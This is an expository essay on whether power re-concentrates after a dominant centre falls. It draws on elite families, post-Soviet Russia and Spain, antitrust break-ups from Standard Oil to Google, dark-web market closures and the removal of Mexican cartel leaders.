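Michels argued that a small group always ends up in charge. His older contemporary Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist and sociologist, was more interested in how that group's membership changes. He called this process the circulation of elites, and described history as "a graveyard of aristocracies". He thought that in a stable society, the governing class admits able people from below and loses some of its weaker members. If it closes itself off, inferior people accumulate at the top and capable people at the bottom, until the capable people overthrow the governing class and take its place.

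His theory predicts succession and implies that families who lose power because they have decayed should not regain it. Economists can check this by following families across a revolution or a war.

China is a hard test because the Communist Party tried to prevent such a recovery. It redistributed land around 1950 and labelled families by class. During the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, a "landlord" label could lead to persecution. Alberto Alesina and colleagues (2020) combined archival records with modern census and survey data to compare families over three generations by their pre-revolutionary status. They found that the revolution largely removed the former elite's economic advantage for a time, but that the elite's grandchildren now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. They also found evidence that these families had passed on skills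 and values, and that their networks of relatives had survived.

The landowners' grandchildren have recovered only partly, since a 16% lead in income is small compared with the gap between a landlord and a tenant. Their recovery has also been only economic. The Party that took their grandparents' land still governs China, and the old landowners have not returned to power as a class.

After the Confederacy's defeat in the American Civil War, the old elite regained both wealth and political power. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. In an invented example, two planters are each worth $20,000. One holds $15,000 of it in enslaved people, while the other holds $5,000 in enslaved people and owns much more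 land. Emancipation costs the first planter three times as much as the second.

Wealth fell by 38% at the median and by 75% among the richest, according to *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable*, Bunk's article about research by Ager and colleagues. The researchers found that households with more slave wealth were still substantially poorer in 1870 than households that had once been equally wealthy. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriage and connections to other elite families may have helped, while skills and a talent for business seem to have mattered less. These findings fit poorly with Pareto's expectation that ability decides who rises.

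All the families compared were rich before the war, so catching up means that sons did as well as the sons of other formerly rich men. This does not show that planters as a class regained their 1860 share of Southern wealth.

White Democrats restored their political control of the Southern states more than twenty years before the sons had made up the economic loss. During Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention that ended in 1877, well over a thousand Black men held public office in the South. By the end of that period, about twelve years after the war, White Democrats had regained control of every Southern state government. After George White of North Carolina left Congress in 1901, no Southern state sent another Black representative until voters in Georgia and Texas elected two in 1972.

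The South did not, however, regain its hold on the presidency. Before the war, slaveholders had been president for about fifty of the country's first seventy-two years. Southern members of Congress did later become powerful enough to block civil rights laws.

Elite families also survived the fall of the Ming, whom the Manchus quickly replaced in the East Asian state system. Shiue and Keller (2025) found in *People versus Places* that these families kept their position even though the regions that suffered most from the fighting did badly for a long time afterwards. Families more exposed to the destruction turned to the civil service examinations, which led to government posts, and so recovered a share of political power as officials of the new dynasty.

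In all three cases the families did better than Pareto's theory suggests. Their return to office depended mostly on who controlled the government. The Manchus needed educated administrators and recruited them through the examinations. White Southerners could take over state governments once federal troops stopped protecting Black voters. China's former landlords faced a ruling party that had its own army and no reason to let them back in, so what they could pass on to their children helped mainly in schools and the labour market. Inheritance can therefore help a family regain wealth under almost any regime, but it leads to power only where the new rulers need the family's help or cannot keep the family out.

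### Russia, 1991 to the mid-2000s

Communist hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991. Its failure destroyed what remained of the Soviet Communist Party's authority, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had broken up into fifteen states. The new Russian state had an elected president, Boris Yeltsin, and an elected parliament that soon opposed him.

Power inside Russia then spread to regional governments and a few businessmen. Regional governments withheld taxes or negotiated special treaties with Moscow, and Tatarstan refused to sign the general treaty of 1992. Chechnya drove out the Russian army in 1996. The government sold state companies cheaply, and in the "loans for shares" deals of 1995 and 1996 a few bankers obtained large stakes in oil and metal producers. Two of the new tycoons, Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, also had great influence over national television.

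The means to gather this power again appeared early. Yeltsin dissolved parliament in September 1993 and had tanks fire on its building in October. In December, voters approved a constitution that gave the president control over the government and wide powers to rule by decree. Yeltsin was too unpopular, too ill and too short of money to make full use of these powers. His successor, Vladimir Putin, was a former KGB officer whom Yeltsin had chosen as prime minister. Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, just as rising oil prices began to refill the treasury.

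Putin took on the rival centres one at a time. In 2000 he sent envoys to oversee the regions and began removing the governors from the upper house of parliament. Gusinsky and Berezovsky left the country that year, and the state-controlled company Gazprom took over Gusinsky's television channel in 2001. Police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos and the richest man in Russia, in October 2003, and the state oil company Rosneft acquired Yukos's main production unit in December 2004. By then the pro-Putin party had gained more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. After terrorists attacked a school in Beslan in September 2004, Putin ended the direct election of governors.

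A dominant centre had returned within about fourteen years. The Communist Party did not regain power, so in terms of parties this was a succession. There was less change among senior officials. Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White estimated in 1996 that about three-quarters of Yeltsin's had come from the old Soviet administrative elite. The 1991 partition of the Soviet Union into separate republics remained in place throughout.

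### Spain after 1975

Spain also began its transition with officials of the old regime in charge. General Francisco Franco had ruled since the civil war of the 1930s, and when he died in November 1975 his chosen successor, Juan Carlos, became king. In July 1976 the king appointed Adolfo Suárez, who had led Franco's official political movement, as prime minister. Suárez persuaded the parliament Franco had created to approve a law for free elections, which in effect abolished that parliament. He legalised the Communist Party in April 1977 and won the election in June.

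In the summer of 1977, no single group controlled what happened next in Spain, even though much of the old order remained. The army, the police and most judges were the same, the rich kept their property, and an amnesty soon protected officials from prosecution. But Suárez's party lacked a majority, so it had to negotiate with Socialists, Communists and Catalan nationalists, first over economic policy and then over the constitution that voters approved in December 1978. The constitution made the government depend on parliament and allowed regions to govern themselves, and by 1983 there were seventeen regional governments.

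Two events then tested the arrangement. In February 1981 officers seized the parliament building, hoping the rest of the army would join them. The king ordered the army to stay loyal, and the coup collapsed within a day. In October 1982 the Socialists won 202 of 350 seats, Suárez's old party almost disappeared, and the government handed over power. Control of the national government has passed between left and right several times since then, so power at that level has stayed dispersed for more than forty years.

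Russia held elections too, but no sitting president lost one. In 1999 the presidency passed to the outgoing president's chosen successor. The two constitutions help explain the difference, because a Russian president could govern against parliament, while a Spanish prime minister who lost parliament's support could be out of office within days. The economy also mattered, because much of Russia's private wealth was in a few oil and metal companies, which a president with loyal prosecutors could seize without ruining production. Spain also wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies, and it joined in 1986. We cannot tell from two countries alone which of these causes mattered most.

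Spain avoided a new centre of power without destroying the old elite. Franco's supporters gave up their monopoly on government partly because they could keep so much else. Spain's path fits the high rate of democracy that Geddes and colleagues found after insiders change the rules, whereas the revolutionaries Skocpol studied took the opposite course.

### Syria and Bangladesh

Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria collapsed on 8 December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive. Past cases give conflicting odds that democracy would follow. Geddes and her colleagues had classed his regime as partly a dominant-party one, and after 1990 about two in three regimes of that broad type gave way to democracy. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy.

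Events have so far followed the second figure. The rebels' leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025. A constitutional declaration in March gave him a five-year transition and the right to appoint a third of the legislature, and in October most of the other members were chosen by local electoral bodies rather than the public. He did not control the whole country, and many civilians were killed in 2025 when government forces and their allies fought armed groups from the Alawite and Druze minorities. But in January 2026 the army took most of the territory held by Kurdish-led forces in the north-east, and their commanders agreed to join the national army. By early 2026 the most likely outcome was a succession, with some power still dispersed in Druze areas of the south.

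In Bangladesh, student protests forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to flee on 5 August 2024 after fifteen years in office. United Nations investigators estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died in the repression. The army did not take power, and an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus prepared elections. It also banned the activities of Hasina's party, the Awami League. In November 2025 a court in Dhaka sentenced Hasina to death in her absence.

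The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the election of February 2026 with a large majority, and its leader, Tarique Rahman, became prime minister. His father ruled the country in the late 1970s, and his mother was prime minister in the 1990s and again in the 2000s. Pareto would probably not have called this a new elite, because one of the two families that had long competed for power replaced the other. Voters also backed a reform charter that would limit how long a prime minister can serve. The result counts as dispersal if the new government can lose an election and leave office, as Suárez's party did in 1982, but it is harder to call it that while the Awami League, its most likely challenger, cannot stand.

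## What happens after a dominant firm is broken up or overtaken?

A dominant firm can lose its position because a court splits it into several companies, or because a new technology makes what it controls less important. Both events are easier to measure than the fall of a ruler, since researchers can count a firm's sales. But break-ups are very rare. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), the 1984 split of the Bell telephone system was the only one in the last hundred years under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American law against monopolisation. Standard Oil, the other famous case, was broken up in 1911.

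### Standard Oil after 1911

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. It kept rivals out by controlling transport, through its own pipelines and exclusive contracts with railways. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split it into 34 companies. By then its share of refining had fallen to roughly 64%, because discoveries in Texas, Oklahoma and California had let in newcomers such as Gulf and Texaco. Some of the dispersal that followed would probably have happened without the court's ruling.

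At first, the breakup of Standard Oil produced only a weak partition, because Standard's shareholders received shares in all the new companies and the new centres therefore had the same owners. Many of the companies also kept to the territories they had served as parts of Standard. Standard Oil of Indiana, for example, sold in the Midwest, and Standard Oil of New York sold in New York and New England. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 1917 that the companies still respected these boundaries. Competition among them grew over the following decades, as some companies that had only refineries looked for oil and others that had oil built refineries.

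Power in American refining has stayed dispersed for more than a century, even though mergers rejoined several pieces of Standard Oil. Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon, Standard Oil of New York became Mobil, and the two merged in 1999, 88 years after the split. BP bought the Ohio and Indiana companies. But the rest of the oil industry had grown in the meantime. The largest American refiner today, Marathon Petroleum, descends from one of the 34 companies and has only about a sixth of national capacity. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, cannot exceed a hundred times the largest firm's percentage share, so it is at most about 1,700 for refining. In 1911, Standard's share alone contributed about 4,100.

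Standard Oil's fragments did better internationally. Three of them belonged to the "Seven Sisters", the companies that controlled most oil production outside the United States and the communist countries from the 1940s to the early 1970s. Governments in the Middle East and elsewhere then took over much of that production.

### The Bell System after 1984

Before its break-up, Bell provided more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States. Its parent company, AT&T, had a similar share of long-distance calls, and its subsidiary Western Electric had 82% of the equipment market. Every long-distance call had to start and end on a local line. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, accusing Bell of using its local lines to shut out rival long-distance carriers and equipment makers. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up the local companies, which became seven independent regional firms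 known as the Baby Bells.

Within a few years of AT&T's breakup, power had dispersed in both equipment and long distance, though to different degrees. The Baby Bells could now buy equipment from anyone. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that Western Electric's share of equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, while the number of manufacturers rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to 65% in 1990 and about 43% in 1998.

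The AT&T settlement split local telephone service among regional firms, known as the Baby Bells. Each inherited a near-monopoly in its own region, so a household in Chicago had one local supplier in 1985, just as it had in 1983. Most of the regional firms later merged.

| Baby Bell in 1984 | Later mergers | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name | AT&T |
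| Pacific Telesis | Bought by Southwestern Bell, 1997 | AT&T |
| Ameritech | Bought by Southwestern Bell, 1999 | AT&T |
| BellSouth | Bought by the new AT&T, 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with Nynex, 1997, and GTE, 2000 | Verizon |
| Nynex | Merged with Bell Atlantic, 1997 | Verizon |
| US West | Bought by Qwest, 2000, and CenturyLink, 2011 | Lumen |

If the seven companies had each kept an equal part of Bell's 85% and nothing else had changed, the mergers would have raised the national concentration index for local service from about 1,030 to about 3,100. The old Bell System's share alone had contributed more than 7,200. On this rough calculation, the mergers reversed a third of the split's reduction in concentration within 22 years.

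More than three-quarters of American adults now live in homes without a landline, and cable companies compete for many of the rest. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile serve nearly all mobile customers, and the first two are descendants of Bell. The industry has partially reconsolidated and the market is still highly concentrated, but no company dominates it as Bell did.

### Did the break-up fail?

A giant company called AT&T exists again, but the break-up appears to have increased innovation in the years that followed. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. The two groups grew in parallel until 1982 and then diverged. Between 1982 and 1990, American inventors filed an estimated 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than they would have without the split, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The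 95% confidence interval is 7% to 31%.

Other companies accounted for the increase. To estimate what Bell would have done if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), weighted to match Bell's record before 1982. Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents than this estimate. But they filed about 16 more of the most heavily cited patents a year than a similar estimate for those patents, so Bell's best research doesn't seem to have suffered.

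About half of the extra patents came from firms that already worked in the same narrow field, which suggests that capable rivals had been waiting for access. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies. A monopolist has less reason to pursue inventions that threaten its existing income. Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if they expected to be recorded.

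Research spending in telecommunications also rose, from 4% to about 6% of sales, which suggests that firms weren't just patenting more of what they invented. Changes in computing don't explain the result, because the increase is still 16% without software and data patents. The larger limitation for this question is that the study ends in 1990, before the Baby Bells began to merge and power partly gathered again. It shows that the break-up brought a benefit, but not how much of that benefit the mergers later took away.

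Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase of 15% in oil-related patents after the 1911 split. This evidence is weaker because they had to identify oil technologies from patents of the 1930s. That method may favour fields that grew for other reasons, such as the spread of the car.

### From IBM to Microsoft to Google

IBM lost its central position in computing without a break-up. It made roughly 70% of mainframes, the large computers that businesses used in the 1960s and 1970s. The government sued in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, on the day it announced the Bell settlement. By then, to launch a personal computer quickly, IBM had bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and had let Microsoft sell the same system to others. Rival manufacturers soon sold compatible machines, and IBM lost the personal computer market as a result. It lost about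 $8 billion in 1993 and sold its personal computer business in 2005.

By the late 1990s, Microsoft supplied more than 95% of the operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers. A judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later, and Microsoft accepted rules on its conduct instead. Google then came to dominate web search, handling about 80% of American searches in 2009 and 89% in 2020. Its Android operating system for phones overtook Windows in 2017 as the one people most often used to reach the web, though each had a share of only about 38%.

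IBM and Microsoft both kept their original markets. IBM still makes nearly all mainframes, and Windows still runs most personal computers. Increasing returns protected each company in its own product but helped it little in the next one. Someone who studied only mainframes would therefore miss the two successions in computing as a whole, each of which took ten to twenty years.

Lawyers and economists disagree about how much the antitrust cases contributed. Under government pressure, IBM began to price its software separately from its machines in 1969, which helped independent software firms. With courts monitoring its conduct, Microsoft may have treated the young Google more cautiously. But the personal computer and the web would have shifted demand anyway, and nobody can observe how IBM would have fared without a lawsuit.

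### Where the profit goes

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed a more general explanation of such shifts, which he called the "conservation of attractive profits". He and Michael Raynor set it out in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003).

While a product is not yet good enough for its customers, a firm that designs all the parts together can make it perform better, so integrated firms such as the early IBM earn the most. Eventually the product does more than most customers need, and they stop paying extra for further improvement. Manufacturers then compete on price and convenience, and they agree on standard connections between the parts. Once any company can assemble the product from standard parts, it becomes a commodity and the assemblers' profits disappear. The assemblers still want to offer something better or faster than their rivals, but their ability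 to do so now depends on the part that most limits performance. Profit moves to the firms that make this part, because they have a reason to design it as an integrated whole, which makes it hard to copy.

Suppose an integrated computer costs 700 to make and sells for 1,000. After standardisation, assemblers sell a similar machine for 800. They pay 300 for ordinary parts, 350 for the processor and operating system, and 140 for assembly, which leaves them a profit of 10. The two firms that supply the processor and operating system spend 100 to do so and earn a profit of 250. Total profit per machine therefore falls from 300 to 260, and nearly all of it now goes to those two suppliers instead of the computer maker. Buyers also pay 200 less.

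Under this principle, power moves along a supply chain, dispersing in one layer and gathering in the next. This is easy to confirm after the fact, because a product with ten neighbouring layers will usually have at least one that is profitable. To test the principle fairly, a forecaster would have to name the part that limits performance before the profits move, and set a deadline. The principle would be wrong if, in most cases where a layer became a commodity, returns in the neighbouring layers did not rise, which would mean that customers had kept the gain. This may have happened with solar panels. Their price fell by about 90% in the 2010s, and makers of silicon, cells and panels have all gone through periods of heavy losses.

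The case for the principle would also be weaker if integrated firms often kept their profits long after their products were good enough, as Apple has. Christensen said in 2007 that his theory predicted failure for the iPhone, but it became one of the most profitable products ever made. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2013 that the theory fits business buyers, who compare specifications and prices, better than consumers, who may keep paying for ease of use and design. If Thompson is right, an integrated centre can last much longer in consumer markets than Christensen expected.

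### A century of concentration

The histories of famous firms can't show whether power has gathered in the economy as a whole. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the share of the largest American businesses rose persistently over a hundred years, first mainly in manufacturing and mining, and since the 1970s mainly in services, retail and wholesale. According to Chicago Booth's *Recessions May Be Surprisingly Good for Your Health*, a digest of business research, the top 0.1% of companies held 47% of corporate assets in the 1930s and now hold 88%.

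Kwon and colleagues link the trend to economies of scale, because concentration rose most where firms invested heavily in research and information technology. If large scale lowers costs, the pieces of a divided firm have good reason to merge, as the Baby Bells did. But the top 0.1% contains several thousand corporations, so its rising share does not mean that any market has a single centre. It also does not show whether the same companies stay in the group.

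Many leading firms do not keep their position. Mark Perry of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted only 52 companies that were on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 500 largest American firms in both 1955 and 2019. This figure exaggerates how often leaders fail, because some companies left the list by merging with others on it, and *Fortune* added service companies in the 1990s, which pushed out smaller manufacturers. James Bessen and colleagues (2020) measured something narrower, the chance that one of the leading firms in an industry loses its place. That chance rose for several decades after 1970 but has fallen sharply since 2000, especially in industries where the leaders invested heavily in their own software.

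Random proportional growth would produce rising concentration with changing leaders, which amounts to repeated succession. The decline in turnover since 2000 suggests that succession is becoming less common and that leading firms are lasting longer. Neither study follows markets in which a dominant firm has just fallen, so they provide a baseline for judging Standard Oil and Bell, as the share of years with a dominant state did for East Asia.

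### Wu's cycle

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that communications industries move in a cycle. Outsiders invent a medium, and at first many amateurs and small firms can use it. Then someone offers a more reliable product by bringing the whole industry under one organisation, and the medium closes to them. The new monopolist buys or suppresses inventions that threaten it, until a new technology or the government opens the industry again.

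The early telephone is his best example, and one of the clearest cases in any industry of a dominant firm regaining its position. Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies opened. By 1907 they had about half of all American telephones. Under its president Theodore Vail, AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. By the early 1930s it had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. In film, by contrast, Thomas Edison's patent trust tried to control the industry from 1908, but independent producers defeated it, and a handful of them built the Hollywood studios. These studios owned the leading cinemas until a Supreme Court ruling in 1948 forced them to separate their cinemas from their film-making business.

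Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, objected that Wu blamed markets for monopolies that governments had helped to create. The history of the telephone partly supports his objection. Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law in 1921, and regulators protected Bell for decades afterwards. In much of Europe, the post office ran the telephones as a legal monopoly, so the industry became a closed system without a competitive struggle. The sociologist Paul Starr thought that Wu drew too stark a contrast between open and closed systems. In Starr's own account of media history, early political decisions send countries down different paths.

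Wu's cycle also has no fixed length, which makes it hard to refute. His industries are not independent cases either, since radio companies went into television and AT&T was active in telephones, radio and film sound. Still, they show that closure has happened repeatedly in one country, sometimes through the restoration of an old power and sometimes through its replacement by a new one, often with the state's help.

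### The cases against Google

American courts have two chances to weaken Google, and so far they have declined to break it up. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Mehta refused and ordered other remedies. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) divides these into three kinds. Google must limit its default contracts to one year, share part of its web index and user data with qualified competitors, and license its search results to them. In the first year, a competitor may use those results for no more than 40% of its queries.

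Sharma expects little from the limits on contracts. Google can still pay to be the default, and Judge Mehta accepted that no rival could outbid it. The other remedies took effect on 3 February 2026 but have barely started. By May, nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify, so Google did not yet have to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In late October, Mehta was still expressing concern about the slow preparations, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*.

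The second case concerns the software that websites use to sell advertising space. An ad server decides which advertisement to show, and an exchange runs the auctions. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies in both and had tied its server to its exchange, AdX. In an opinion unsealed on 16 September 2026, she refused to order Google to sell AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she relied on the appeals court's Microsoft decision, which requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a judge may split a firm.

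Google must instead end the tie, offer AdX's bids to rival ad servers on equal terms, and let websites take their data elsewhere. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that banning one of Google's pricing rules would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory, noting that Brinkema accepted ending monopolies as a proper aim. By October the two sides had agreed on the core remedies, but AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* reports that the government wanted the first connections to rival software within six months and Google wanted twelve. In mid-November they were still working through the final judgment, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, and Google had indicated it would appeal the finding that it broke the law.

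Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale* reports three such refusals in a row, including a judge's refusal to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It also reports that growing competition from AI companies was one of the reasons for letting Google keep Chrome. The possibility that new technology would overtake Google thus became an argument against breaking it up. Sharma doubts that AI companies will erode Google's power much on their own, since Google has built AI into its search engine and Apple has agreed to use Google's AI in its voice assistant.

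The search ruling could still change in either direction. Google has asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn it, or at least to exclude AI companies from receiving data. The Justice Department and most of the states that joined the suit have appealed for stronger remedies (Verdict, *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*). In October 2026, the states asked the court to ban all payments for default status (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court has scheduled arguments in this case and the Meta case for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

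Bell's history gives some reason to doubt that conduct rules will be enough. Watzinger and Schnitzer note that regulators tried such rules on Bell for more than sixty years, and that innovation rose further only after the split. But Bell's local companies were easier to separate than AdX would be. National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes Brinkema's conclusion that selling the exchange would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

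Both sets of Google remedies run for six years. In the first six years after the Bell breakup, AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell by about 25 percentage points. If Google still handles about nine in ten American searches in the early 2030s, the remedies will not have dispersed power in search. Sharma argues that they could still work with Google as the largest search engine, provided that rivals use the shared data to build their own search engines.

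## Do networks regain a centre after losing one?

Courts have split up so few dominant firms that any theory about them depends heavily on each case. Networks lose their hubs much more often. A hub is a point through which a large share of a network's traffic passes, such as a marketplace that most buyers and sellers use. Police can close a marketplace overnight, which gives researchers an exact date. If transactions leave a record, researchers can also compare traffic before and after the closure. A raid can remove a hub that was still growing, whereas an empire usually falls after a long decline that may itself affect what follows.

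### Dark-web markets

Dark-web markets are hidden websites where sellers offer drugs and other illegal goods, mostly for Bitcoin. Many close without warning because police seize them or because the operators disappear with their customers' money, which users call an exit scam. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020) used about 133 million Bitcoin transactions to follow 31 of these markets from June 2011 to July 2019. Twelve closed in exit scams, nine closed after police raids, and three closed because their operators decided to close them.

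Total trade across the markets fell after each of the 24 closures but recovered within nine days on average (median three days). The users who moved to another market had typically traded about ten times as much as those who did not. In the first week, an average of 66% of these migrants went to the same market, and only 4% joined more than one. Excluding Russian-language markets, which few outsiders used, the most popular destination was the largest remaining market in 41% of cases.

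These figures show that trade recovers, but not that a new centre forms. The most popular destination typically reached 27% of all trade within six days, about double its earlier share but far from dominance. Most of the closures also did not remove a centre. ElBahrawy and colleagues (2019), an earlier version of the study, lists what each market received over its lifetime, from $529 million for AlphaBay to about $1,000 for House of Lions. The closures were not independent, since three markets closed on the same day in November 2014 and four in July 2017.

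The FBI seized Silk Road, the first dominant market, in October 2013. A month later, former staff tried to restore it by opening Silk Road 2, which took in about half as much as the original before police closed it in November 2014. Several rivals shared the trade until AlphaBay became dominant in 2016. AlphaBay thus succeeded Silk Road, but this took more than two years, while the attempt to restore the old market began after one month.

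Silk Road's sellers could easily move to other markets. According to *Online Black-Markets*, six others were already open when Silk Road closed, and many of its sellers were active on them. Buyers could check a seller's encryption key to confirm they were dealing with the same person, so sellers kept their reputations when they moved.

Later work partly weakens the case for quick recovery. Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces*, extended the data to early 2021 and separated buyers from sellers. After police closed AlphaBay and another large market, Hansa, in July 2017, the number of buyers soon recovered. But the number of sellers active on several markets at once fell by 97% and stayed low for the rest of the period. These sellers had earned more than any others and had linked the markets together. Some may have switched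 to Monero, a harder-to-trace currency, which would make the fall look larger than it was. The two studies also share several researchers and rely on data from the same company, Chainalysis, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

### Hydra and Archetyp

The Russian-language market Hydra was more dominant than AlphaBay had been. Chainalysis, in *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users*, estimates that Hydra took 93% of all dark-web market revenue from January 2022 until American and German authorities closed it in April. Crystal Intelligence's *Bitcoin & Darknet 2022* (2022) gives a lower share, about 80%. After the closure, daily revenue across all markets fell by almost 90%, from $4.2 million to $447,000, and had not fully recovered by the end of the year. A likely reason is that Hydra's customers had no large Russian-language rival to move to.

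A new centre nonetheless appeared within weeks. A market called OMG!OMG!, which had done almost no business before, reached 65% of revenue on 23 April. In June attackers flooded it with traffic, and many users left for two competitors, Mega and Blacksprut. Blacksprut's share peaked at 68.5% in November, shortly before hackers broke into it. By 2024 another market, Kraken, was earning the most, according to Digital Money Box's *Russia's 'Kraken' Darknet Market Crypto Sales Soar 68% as Global Trade Falls*.

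This looks like repeated succession, but the first step, from Hydra to OMG!OMG!, may have been a restoration. OMG!OMG! offered the same unusual delivery service as Hydra, in which couriers hide the drugs and send the buyer the location. It also sent money to many of the same accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis thinks Hydra's administrators may have been involved but has no definitive evidence.

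Analysts also disagree about how completely the trade recovered. *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown*, by TRM Labs, another tracing company, reported that twelve new Russian-language markets took in 24% more in five months than Hydra had taken that year. Chainalysis found that revenue was still below its old level. *Dark Web*, by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), cites an estimate of $2.5 billion in sales for 2025, compared with Chainalysis's $3.1 billion for 2021, though the two figures may not cover the same markets.

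Australian researchers count the drugs on offer in English-language markets, which provides a check that does not depend on Bitcoin tracing. *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet* (Man, Sutherland and colleagues, 2025) reports that police seized Archetyp, the largest of these markets by listings, in June 2025, and that Abacus, also among the largest, closed in an apparent exit scam a few weeks later.

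| Date | Total listings | Largest market | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 39,554 | Archetyp | up to 34% |
| September 2025 | 39,288 | Drughub | 28% |
| January 2026 | 52,185 | Drughub | 25% |
| May 2026 | about 55,800 | Drughub | 26% |

The totals come from successive bulletins by Man and colleagues and their programme, Drug Trends (2026). Archetyp's share is an upper limit based on its highest count of the year. The May 2026 total comes from Drug Trends' average for fifteen markets. That total leaves out most or all of Dark Matter, which had about 9,000 listings in January, so Drughub's true share was probably nearer 22%.

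Within four months of the seizure, as many drugs were on offer as before. Almost a year after it, no market had even a third of the listings, and the Herfindahl index was only about 1,500. So far, the outcome among English-language markets is dispersal. However, listings don't measure sales, and one market may sell far more per listing than another. Abacus was reportedly the largest Western market by value, although Archetyp had more listings.

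### Mexican cartels

Unlike market websites, drug cartels have territory to defend. When a cartel loses its leader, its rivals may try to take its towns and roads by force. Mexico's government began a campaign against the cartels in December 2006 and made capturing or killing their leaders a priority.

Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, compared municipalities where a leader was removed with similar ones where none was. Killings rose in the places that lost a leader. The increase in drug-related killings came mostly in the first six months, while the increase among the general population lasted longer. Removing lieutenants raised violence only in places important for transporting drugs.

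Good Authority, a political science website, summarises four ways the researchers think this happens. Possible successors fight one another, rival cartels attack while the group is weak, local members begin to prey on residents, and the cartel may retaliate against the government. The first two are contests for the fallen leader's position. The third is closer to Olson's roving bandits, because Magaloni, Calderón and colleagues argue that local cells act with less restraint once the chain of command breaks.

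The estimates have held up fairly well. A check recorded in FORRT's replication database, in the entry *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, reproduced 13 of 15 claims with the original data and code. The other two failed because of a small mismatch in sample size and results that fell exactly on the threshold for significance. In a separate study, *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015) found that capturing a leader raised a municipality's homicide rate by about 80% for at least a year.

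Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found instead that violence fell briefly after some removals, then rose as groups fragmented and new ones appeared. The early fall occurred only when the authorities arrested a middle-ranking leader, not when they killed someone or removed the top leader. Both accounts predict more violence eventually, but they differ on whether a weakened group is at first less able to fight.

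In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), the Harvard economist Melissa Dell used close mayoral elections to study where the drug trade went during the crackdown led by the president's party, the PAN. She compared towns where the PAN narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost, since these should otherwise be similar. Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow wins. The evidence suggested that rival traffickers were trying to seize territory from groups the crackdown had weakened.

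Dell also modelled the roads as a network in which traffickers choose the cheapest route to the United States. Suppose a route through one town costs 10 and one through another costs 12. If a new mayor's crackdown raises the cost of the first to 15, the traffic moves to the second town, although nothing has changed there. Dell found that PAN victories did divert drugs to other routes, where violence increased. The traffic survived the loss of a route, much as dark-web trade survived the loss of a website, but it did not gather around a new national centre.

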